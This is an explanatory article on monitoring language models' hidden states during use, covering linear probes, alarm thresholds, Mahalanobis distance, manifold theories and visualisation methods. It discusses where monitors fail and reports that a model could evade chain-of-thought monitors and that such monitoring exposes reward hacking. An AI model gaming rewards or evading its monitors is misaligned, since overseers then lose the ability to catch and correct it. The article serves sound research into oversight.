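# Monitoring a language model's hidden states while it runs, and the use of manifold images to do so

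## What hidden states are and what it means to monitor them

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, that its users never see. Researchers call these lists hidden states, or activations. Each hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token after one layer. A monitor is a program that scores hidden states while the model runs and can raise an alarm, which may stop the answer or send the case to a person. Some monitors look for a single direction in the numbers, while others use the shape of the whole cloud of states. Monitors of the second kind may check whether a state lies on a manifold (a curved surface of few dimensions inside a space of many), or measure how far it lies from normal behaviour using the Mahalanobis distance, which is expressed in units of ordinary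 variation.

The field's imaging language comes from a comparison with medicine. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, proposes an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very likely find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its vulnerability to users who try to trick it. Developers would alternate scans with further training, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. Amodei bet strongly that the science would reach this point within five to ten years. His scan would examine a model before release, whereas a monitor running during use is more like the equipment beside a hospital bed, because it has to assess each conversation as it happens.

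### One token's path through the model

Almost all current language models are transformers. The model first looks a token up in a table and gets a vector, the embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate through it. At any depth the stream is simply the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

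$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. After the last layer the model rescales the state and multiplies it by one more matrix. This yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention takes information from the stream of an earlier token and adds it to the stream of the current one. The hidden state at the question mark of a long question can therefore carry information about the whole question, which is why many monitors use the last token of the prompt.

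Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the space of the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So the 17th number in a hidden state need not mean anything by itself. Directions and distances are more likely to be meaningful, so monitors treat a state as a point in space.

Looped transformers send the stream through the same layers more than once. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses this design. In such a model, "the state after layer 20" is ambiguous unless we also specify the pass.

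### The size of the record

The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Take an answer of 500 tokens, which is typical: Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, give average answers of about 400 and 549 tokens for two collections of chatbot conversations. The record of that one answer is

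$$500 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \approx 65 \text{ million numbers.}$$

At two bytes per number, the hidden states fill about 131 megabytes, while the answer is about 2,000 characters long. The largest Llama 3 model, with 126 layers and a width of 16,384, produces about a billion numbers for the same answer. These counts include only one vector per token per layer and leave out the prompt.

Copying the record out of the graphics processor also takes time. Capturing one hidden state per layer slowed batch processing by 1.0 to 3.3 percent with software that Yu and colleagues wrote for the purpose, and by 20 percent or more with older tools. Processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long when they captured everything available at 325 points in the model, including attention patterns.

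A monitor therefore has to discard nearly all of the record. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) kept only the states at the last prompt token of each of 784 questions, which came to 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers per question. He then took one layer at a time, compressed its vector to 16 numbers and turned those into a single score.

### Before the answer and during it

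A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. In decoding, it produces the rest of the answer one token per step (*VPP*, 2026). *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives 10 milliseconds per token as an example speed. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about five seconds, which leaves plenty of time for a monitoring program that needs a fraction of a millisecond per score.

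A monitor at prefill can act before any text appears. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) takes this approach to harmful requests: its classifier uses only states from before the first token and estimates the probability that the input will draw a harmful response. An operator could decline the request at that point, and the user would see nothing of the bad answer. The drawback is that the monitor has to forecast. Models in ordinary use pick each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday, and the prefill state is the same on both days. (Kazei avoided the problem by always taking the most probable token.)

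During decoding, a monitor can use the answer generated so far. *AERIC* (2026) describes one for dialogues whose harm is implicit. At each step it combines the current hidden state with a stored summary of the prompt and its own earlier scores, without running the model a second time. It reduces each state to 128 numbers, applies three small scoring functions and smooths the result over successive tokens. The classifiers in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) ran in under a millisecond, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical generation. They could stop a harmful answer midway, although a service that displays text as it arrives may already have shown the user the first half.

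### From a hidden state to an alarm

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. *Learning to Stay Safe* gives the standard form:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and uses the second formula to convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1. For a state of 4,096 numbers, that makes 4,097 quantities to learn. Training adjusts them until labelled bad examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. Geometrically, the probe divides the space of hidden states in two with a flat boundary. Google's researchers have built probes for production use with its Gemini models. A good probe shows that the information is present in the state but, as Kazei stresses, not whether the model uses the direction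 defined by the probe's weights.

A score becomes an alarm once somebody fixes a threshold. Suppose a probe scores 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 500 of 10,000 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
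| 0.9 | 60 of 100 | 50 of 10,000 | 60% | 0.5% | 55% |

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. The last column also depends on how rare the bad cases are. At the lower threshold, the probe catches nine in ten harmful requests, but 85 percent of its alarms are for harmless ones.

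Studies often report the AUROC, a single figure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three bad cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The receiver operating characteristic is the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold.

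A probe can have a high AUROC and still make a poor alarm. Connecting the two rows of the table with straight lines gives a ROC curve with an area of about 0.94 under it. Kazei reports almost the same value, 0.944, for a probe that predicts whether the small model Qwen3-1.7B is about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly. The practical usefulness of such a probe depends on the threshold and on how often each outcome occurs.

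### Pattern monitors for image classifiers

Monitoring of this kind predates chatbots. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed a monitor to warn when a car's vision system was operating outside what its training had covered. After training a network, they ran the training images through it again. For each image it classified correctly, they recorded which neurons in a late layer were on (above zero) and which were off, and stored these patterns by class. In operation, the monitor compares a new image's pattern with the stored patterns for the class the network has chosen. It issues a warning if the new pattern differs from every one of them in more than a set number of neurons. Unlike training a probe, this method needs no examples of what might go wrong.

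They tested it on handwritten digits, monitoring a 40-neuron layer of a network that misread 1.19 percent of the test images. The detection and false-alarm rates given here for digits are calculated from their published percentages, using the definitions above. With no tolerance for differences, the monitor caught about 69 percent of the misreadings at a false-alarm rate of about 6.9 percent. With a tolerance of two neurons, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4 percent, but detection fell to 16 percent. A false-alarm rate of 6.9 percent would have to count as small for these results to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the monitor catches a significant portion of the errors at a small false-positive rate. On traffic signs, the strictest setting flagged 32.92 percent of images, although the network misread only 3.27 percent.

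Cheng and colleagues valued the method because it guarantees that when the monitor reports an unseen pattern, no correctly classified training image of that class produced a pattern close to it. The guarantee holds, but unseen patterns are often harmless. Even at the tolerance of two neurons, about two-thirds of the warnings were for digits that the network had read correctly.

Later monitors also stored each neuron's lowest and highest values. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) covers this approach, and the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) presents it alongside the on-off patterns. Neither kind of monitor is easy to apply to language models. The data structure used to store the patterns has a practical limit of around 200 neurons, far fewer than 4,096. Language models also routinely receive unfamiliar input, since most long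 prompts are new, so novelty alone is a weak reason to raise an alarm.

### Hidden states beside text

An alternative is to monitor the text. Filters can check the prompt and the answer, and a second language model can read the whole conversation. These tools need no access to the model's internals, and a person can check their results against the text. But attackers can disguise their words with simple encodings or indirect phrasing, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends activation monitors as one layer of a defence that also includes independent input and output filters.

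Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that monitoring this chain of thought can expose reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing it) that the model's actions alone do not reveal. But in its model card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, and it calls for auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning. That conclusion rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company judges Astra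 less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions.

None of this proves that hidden states contain information missing from the text. Hidden states encode the prompt, so a probe may score well because the prompt alone is enough to make the prediction. Kazei checked this by training other classifiers on only the question's words, length, subject and any year it mentions. In predicting upcoming refusals, the hidden-state probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, it gained about 3 points at most, which is within the noise.

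Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*. Their monitors had to tell whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a document. One monitor used the states from the original run. Others used states that the same model produced on an altered copy of the conversation: a paraphrase, the whole exchange pasted into one message, or a replay under an added system prompt. Access to the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of these substitutes, though the original states helped more on examples where a paraphrase changed what the model did. The result suggests that most of what these monitors detect survives a change of format, and so depends more on the content of the conversation than on one particular computation. It does not show that a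 text filter would have done equally well, because the substitutes still used the model's activations.

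## What the geometry of hidden states could reveal in theory

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. According to the manifold hypothesis, the states a model produces in ordinary use occupy very little of that space. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Li, 2025) states the hypothesis for language models as the claim that meaningful states concentrate near a smooth manifold. A sheet of paper in a room is a simple example of a manifold. The room has three dimensions, but two numbers fix a position on the sheet, even if it is rolled up. We might expect something similar in a language model because grammar and meaning make language regular.

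If normal states lie near a surface of few dimensions, a monitor could learn that surface from a calibration set (the examples that fix what counts as normal) and raise an alarm whenever a state is too far from it. Like the pattern monitors for image classifiers, it would need no examples of misbehaviour. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, covered in the later section on alarms calibrated only on normal behaviour, is one such monitor. This approach works only if misbehaviour pushes the state off the surface and harmless novel inputs leave it there, and the manifold hypothesis guarantees neither.

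### Distance in units of normal variation

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, which makes it a poor measure for a cloud of states that is long in some directions and thin in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the calibration states. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary in each direction and how variations in different directions are correlated. Multiplying by its inverse gives a deviation less weight in directions where the calibration states vary more.

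In a two-dimensional example, normal states scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. A state that moves 1 unit from zero horizontally scores $1/10 = 0.1$, well within normal variation. A state that moves 1 unit vertically scores $1/0.1 = 10$. Both moves cover the same Euclidean distance, but only the vertical one leaves the thin band where normal states lie. Some methods omit the square root, which changes the scores to 0.01 and 100 but keeps their order.

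The formula describes an ellipsoid, so its scores can be misleading when the surface curves. Suppose that normal states are spread evenly around a circle. Their average is the centre, where no normal state falls, yet a state there scores 0 while every normal state scores about 1.4. Using several centres helps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for image classifiers in which each class has its own centre and the monitor takes the distance to the nearest one.

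$\Sigma$ is also hard to estimate. For a state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million separate entries, and its estimate has no inverse if there are fewer calibration examples than dimensions. Designers therefore often compress the states first, typically with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. In the two-dimensional case, compressing to one direction would keep the horizontal one and discard the vertical move that scored 10.

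Keeping every direction can also make detection worse, because many directions in which the data vary little are irrelevant to the problem. Li and colleagues measured this effect on four image classifiers. They used both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the principal components, then kept the number that gave the best detection. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. A monitor in operation couldn't choose the number this way, because it would need the unfamiliar images in advance. In one classifier, the components that helped detect one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others.

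### A theory of states in motion

The Mahalanobis distance judges one state at a time. Zhang and colleagues also want to describe how states move during generation, and they propose Dynamical Manifold Evolution Theory for the purpose. They assume that states stay near the manifold and move along it smoothly. They also assume that the manifold contains attractor basins, regions that draw in nearby states as a valley collects water, and that each basin corresponds to a coherent pattern of meaning or grammar. In symbols,

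$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\nabla V(h) + g(h,u)$$

where $V$ is the height of an imagined landscape, $-\nabla V$ points downhill, and $g$ is the push that the context $u$ gives to the state. Zhang and colleagues pair the downhill term with a transformer's feed-forward parts and the push with attention. Each layer's addition to the residual stream then looks like one small step along the path.

Nobody can measure $V$, so they work with three proxies, which use the final-layer states of successive tokens:

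- **State continuity, $C$**, is the average distance between one token's state and the next. Despite the name, a high value means a jumpy path.
- **Clustering quality, $Q$**, compares each state's distance to the other members of its cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1, and high values mean well-separated clusters.
- **Topological persistence, $P$**, adds up how long clusters and loops survive as one joins states across ever larger gaps.

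The proxies do not match the equation. The equation describes how a state changes from layer to layer, and the theory requires each of these changes to be small. $C$ measures the jump from one token to the next, and the model receives a newly chosen word as input between the two. A path can therefore be smooth across layers but not across tokens, or the reverse.

$Q$ and $P$ also do not depend on the order of the states, so only $C$ can distinguish a path from an unordered set of points. Four states at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line form the same clusters in any order, but $C$ is 1 if they arrive in that order and 1.67 if they arrive as 0, 2, 1, 3. Shuffling the states in time should not change $Q$, so it is odd that Zhang and colleagues report a significantly higher $Q$ for real sequences than for the same states shuffled.

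Their experiments covered six models, four types of prompt and 40 combinations of sampling settings, and mainly tested whether the proxies predict text quality after controlling for the model and the settings. Perplexity, which measures how badly a second model predicts the text, rose with $C$ and fell with $Q$ and $P$, as the theory requires. A regression explained 54.8 percent of the variation in log-perplexity with all three proxies, 54.6 percent with $C$ as the only proxy, and 51.0 percent with only $P$, so the model and the settings probably account for most of the explained variation.

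The coefficient for $C$ is +0.015 in the main results but −0.96 in an appendix to the paper, so even the sign of the effect is in doubt. A change of units could explain the difference in size but not the change of sign. The appendix also has a strongly significant coefficient of −0.55 after shuffling, although Zhang and colleagues write that shuffling brings it close to zero.

The evidence for the manifold itself is also limited. Three principal components captured 81.3 percent of the variation across texts, which suggests that the states fill few dimensions. All 1,080 runs passed the stricter test of capturing 85 percent of the variation within a single text, but the published algorithm uses as many components as it needs to reach 85 percent, so any run would pass.

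Zhang and colleagues tried $C$ as a live monitor. Whenever it crossed a threshold, a controller lowered the temperature, the setting that governs how randomly the model picks words. Perplexity fell from 48.5 to 14.6, and the vocabulary became less varied. But lowering the temperature makes text more predictable whether or not $C$ triggers the change. In five longer runs, the average improvement was only 1.9, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

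They acknowledge that they infer the landscape, the manifold and the attractors from how trajectories behave and cannot derive them from the model's weights, and they present the pairing with transformer parts as an analogy. A monitor's designer therefore can't use the theory to work out in advance where the normal region ends or what lies beyond it. The tests also concern fluency and coherence, and harmful text can be both fluent and coherent.

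### Unusual states and harmful ones

Robotics is useful for studying the difference between unusual and harmful inputs, because a robot either completes its task or doesn't. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, on five simulated tasks. None of 100 attempts failed when they changed the colours of the images, compared with 43 of 100 on unaltered images. All the runs share one random seed, so the exact numbers are not strong evidence, but an alarm for unusual colours would clearly have been useless for predicting failure in these runs.

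Mahato and Ren also trained a probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. It reached an AUROC of 0.972 on failed attempts in which a black rectangle covered part of the image, but it issued an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt on unaltered images. The AUROC is also inflated, because training and testing used the same starting positions.

We should expect a model to fail sometimes even on familiar input. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the conditions of use match those of training exactly, because a finite training set represents rare cases poorly.

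Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish between out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, and out-of-model-scope detection, which looks for inputs on which a particular model is wrong. Their example is an image classifier that is right on 93.7 percent of ordinary photographs and on 80.4 percent after a moderate increase in brightness. Given 1,000 photographs of each kind, a monitor that recognises brightened images perfectly would flag all 1,000 brightened ones, including the 804 that the classifier got right, and miss all 63 errors on the ordinary ones. This perfect detector of novelty would catch 76 percent of the classifier's errors and raise false alarms on 46 percent of its correct answers.

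A monitor of hidden states may fail to detect that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal states for the two overlapped. Their broader conclusion, that feature distance measures the wrong thing, concerns classifiers with a few fixed classes. A language model learns far more distinctions, but it may not have learned the one a monitor needs.

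One remedy is to raise an alarm only when a change makes performance worse. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) does this by comparing a robot's expected performance in a new environment with its expected performance in training. If a drone flies equally well in any light, a change in light should then raise no alarm. The paper proves limits on both false alarms and misses. However, the robot has to act in the new environment a few times, and the detector has to observe how well each attempt went. With a language model, the harm from a bad answer may appear much later or not at all.

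Another approach looks in the hidden states for a feature whose meaning is known. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a robot model's hidden states to estimate how far the task has advanced, and treats stalled progress as the warning sign. The monitor was trained only on ordinary runs. Its AUROC was 0.796 on the tasks used to train competing detectors and 0.833 on tasks held out from them, and it was the only detector compared that did not do worse on the held-out tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a similar check for aircraft. The system should discard a landing estimate if the internal features that the estimate depends on are missing, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident.

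This problem is more awkward with language models. If the calibration set contains fluent false answers that nobody has caught, the hidden states that produced them become part of the monitor's baseline for normal.

### Three meanings of observability

Researchers who work on hidden states often promise "observability", a word with more than one meaning. In software engineering, a system is observable if its operators can find out what it is doing from the data it emits, such as logs, response times and error counts. The software by Yu and colleagues that exports hidden states provides this kind of observability. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an audit of activation monitors, uses the word in a related way, for the transcript and system information available to a monitor without access to hidden states.

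In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs determine its internal state. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that language models that generate text from text are observable. Such a model has no memory apart from the tokens in its context window, so anyone who sees all those tokens knows its state. The activations can be computed from the tokens and the weights.

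The argument fails if there is a hidden system prompt, meaning instructions that a provider places before the user's text. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 100 different one-token system prompts and let it generate up to 100 tokens. The largest group of prompts that led to identical text made up about 35 percent of the total, compared with 20 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. The hidden states within such a group differed, but a user couldn't have detected this from the output. They also constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B reproduce its normal answer for a while and then invite the user to follow a link. One-token prompts are artificial and these models are old, but the reasoning doesn't depend on either.

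Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, uses "observability" in a narrower, statistical sense. It means how well a linear probe on a middle layer can predict the model's error on each token, beyond what can be predicted from the model's own confidence and the length of the state vector. He measures this with a partial rank correlation, which removes the parts of the probe's score and the error that those two quantities explain, then correlates what remains. "Error" here means a poor prediction of the next token, not false reasoning. Carmichael finds that some models keep this signal through training and others lose it. Those measurements belong with the detectors trained on labelled examples.

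A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an operator may log every hidden state of a model even though no linear probe can detect the model's errors from them. The model would still be observable in the control-theory sense if all its text were visible.

### The information ceiling

If visible text determines the hidden states, the states cannot contain information that the text lacks. Gao makes this precise. Let $O$ be everything an observer can see at the moment of monitoring, $A = f(O)$ the hidden state that the model computes from it, and $Y$ the outcome the monitor should predict, such as a harmful action. Then

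$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

Given $O$, $A$ provides no further information about $Y$, because the hidden states can be computed from the text. Any rule that raises alarms from hidden states can therefore be turned into one that raises the same alarms from text, so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible hidden-state monitor.

The argument requires $O$ to include everything the model used. If a provider withholds the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, an outside auditor could learn things from the hidden states that are not in the visible conversation. The ceiling still applies to the provider, who sees everything the model used.

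Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, for standard transformers with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same state. Someone could still create such collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The theorem also does not cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory.

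They also recovered prompts exactly from one layer's states at every position. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then repeats this for each later position, using the tokens already found. The states therefore contain exactly the same information as the text.

That equality concerns information, but a monitor also has to extract the information with a reasonable amount of computing. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, yet finding them may take an impractical amount of computing. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for the reverse problem, where each set of states has a single correct source text and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. The best possible text monitor in Gao's argument has no limits on computation or training data and could contain a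 full copy of the language model, but real text monitors are much smaller.

A probe saves computation because the model has already processed the text. A linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a second model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, about two million times as many.

A probe that reads hidden states may also need fewer labelled examples than a text classifier. If a monitor has to recognise the same dangerous request in ten languages, a small text classifier trained from scratch would need examples in each. If the language model places all ten versions close together in its hidden space, examples in one language might be enough for a probe. Whether the model does this has to be tested, and the answer may differ between kinds of request.

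The ceiling also limits what a successful probe can prove. Predicting deception better than a particular text classifier shows only that the probe outperforms that classifier, and Gao warns against treating the gain as evidence of privileged information or hidden intent. For claims of efficiency, he requires either a curve of performance against the number of training examples or a comparison in which both monitors have the same resources.

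## Pictures of hidden states made by dimension reduction

Hidden states with 4,096 dimensions cannot be plotted directly, so researchers use dimension reduction to turn each one into two or three numbers, the coordinates of a dot in a scatter plot. They then colour the dots by a known property, such as the layer or whether the answer was right, and check whether dots of the same colour cluster together.

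Flattening hidden states onto a page distorts the distances between them. On a page, at most five dots can lie within one unit of a central dot while staying more than one unit away from each other. In 4,096 dimensions, a state can have 8,192 such neighbours, two along each axis. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no space with a fixed number of dimensions can keep a dataset's neighbours close and its non-neighbours far apart. Every method therefore makes errors, and it helps to know which ones a plot's method tends to make.

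### PCA

For a plot, principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only two directions: the one along which the states vary most and, at right angles to it, the one with the most remaining variation. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are these directions, each with length 1, and $\mu$ is the average state, a state $h$ appears at

$$x = v_1 \cdot (h-\mu), \qquad y = v_2 \cdot (h-\mu)$$

The plot is an orthogonal projection of the hidden states onto two chosen directions. This projection can shrink distances but never increase them, so dots that are far apart in the plot represent states at least that far apart in the full space. Dots that overlap may also represent states that are far apart, because the plot omits every difference outside those two directions.

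PCA also keeps the directions in which the states vary most, and that variation may be uninformative. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that the state vectors in GPT-2 and LLaMA are much longer in later layers than in earlier ones. Length would have dominated their plots of the layers, so they rescaled every state to length 1. They also left the first token of each text out of most plots, because its states are so long that they hide the structure of the others.

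### t-SNE

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, gives up on distances and tries to keep neighbours together. For each state $i$, it turns the distance $d_{ij}$ to every other state $j$ into a weight $a_{ij}$, then divides by the total so that the results are probabilities:

$$a_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{j|i} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} a_{ik}}$$

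The probability is high for close states and almost zero for distant ones. The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each state so that all states have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, which is called the perplexity (a different sense of the word from the measure of text quality above). After averaging $p_{j|i}$ with $p_{i|j}$, the algorithm places the dots on the page and computes a similar set of probabilities from their positions, using $1/(1+\text{distance}^2)$ in place of the exponential. It then moves the dots step by step to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

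Earlier theory had shown that strongly separated clusters in the data appear as clusters in the plot. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) found that one cannot reliably infer the reverse, from plot to data. Their argument uses the formula above, in which adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. This factor cancels, so the plot does not change.

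A t-SNE plot doesn't show how far apart clusters really are. Bergam and colleagues prove that a perfectly separated plot can come from data with any degree of separation, down to almost none. For example, suppose states in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and states in different clusters are 3 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by less than half a percent, but t-SNE draws exactly the same picture. This can happen in practice because independent noise in thousands of directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such noise is sometimes an advantage.

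t-SNE is worse at showing outliers. The probabilities for each state add up to 1, so even a state that is far from all the others is assigned neighbours, and the plot pulls its dot towards them. In a large t-SNE plot, the gap between an outlier and the other dots can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice, Bergam and colleagues seldom saw a gap above 0.2 times the width. When they plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudsters apart from the other users, but t-SNE mixed them in. They call t-SNE "the wrong tool" for detecting outliers, so a t-SNE map is likely to be a poor way to spot abnormal hidden states.

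A point in the middle of the data can distort a plot more than an outlier can. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, that point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In a plot of a language model's vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 points placed in a similar way halved the separation between topics, while adding 1,100 outliers did not reduce it.

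### UMAP

Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) in *UMAP* (2018). It links each state to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. It then builds a second graph from dots on the page and moves the dots until the two graphs match as well as possible. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives the measure of mismatch as the cross-entropy. For a pair with weight $p$ in the data and $q$ on the page, this is

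$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The first term penalises neighbours that end up far apart, and the second penalises non-neighbours that end up close together. This pulls linked dots together and pushes unlinked dots apart.

UMAP's theory assumes that data are spread evenly over a manifold. Real data are not, so the algorithm measures distance in local units, which are longer where states are sparse. The size of a cluster in the image is therefore a poor guide to how much its states vary.

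Sources disagree about how well the overall layout of these pictures reflects the data. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) says UMAP keeps global structure better than t-SNE, and Ning and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. But *SQuadMDS* (2022) cites experiments in which the large-scale arrangement in both methods depended mostly on where the dots started, so two runs from different random starts are likely to give different arrangements. It seems safer not to draw conclusions from which clusters are next to each other.

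Bergam and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on UMAP. It drew much the same clusters for a real single-cell dataset as for an impostor dataset with almost no separation, though in different positions. Adding a single point at the average of the data distorted UMAP's plot less than t-SNE's.

### PHATE

PHATE starts from a random walk. Imagine someone hopping from state to state, with short hops more likely than long ones. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, set out the steps. The algorithm first computes the distance $E_{ij}$ between every pair of states and converts it into an affinity:

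$$K_{ij} = \tfrac12 e^{-(E_{ij}/\epsilon_i)^\alpha} + \tfrac12 e^{-(E_{ij}/\epsilon_j)^\alpha}$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the distance from state $i$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply affinity falls with distance. Dividing each row of the affinity matrix by its sum gives a matrix $P$ of hopping probabilities, and $P^t$ contains the probabilities after $t$ hops. PHATE compares the logarithms of these probabilities for every pair of starting points, so two states count as close if walks from them tend to end in the same places. Multidimensional scaling then arranges the dots so that distances on the page approximate the differences between these logarithms.

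Because the walk passes through the data, PHATE is good at showing gradual progressions and branches that a nearest-neighbour map might break up. Like t-SNE, though, it has difficulty with extreme outliers. If state $i$ is very distant, $\epsilon_i$ is also very large, and the ratio $E_{ij}/\epsilon_i$ approaches 1 for every other state $j$. The outlier's affinities therefore settle near $\tfrac12 e^{-1}\approx 0.18$, and moving it ten times farther away would hardly change the picture.

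Researchers first applied PHATE to neural networks to study training. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) trained a network of 192 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then drew one dot for each neuron at each of 300 passes through the training data. Their version of the method, M-PHATE, links each neuron to similar neurons at the same pass and to itself at other passes. In the picture, the neurons' positions change a lot early in training and only slightly later.

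They also checked the picture against the data, which few studies do. Even the best method, M-PHATE, preserved only 26 percent of each neuron's ten nearest neighbours at the same moment in training, compared with 6 percent for t-SNE and 5 percent for ordinary PHATE. M-PHATE was much better at following one neuron over time, where it preserved 95 percent, compared with 96 percent for t-SNE.

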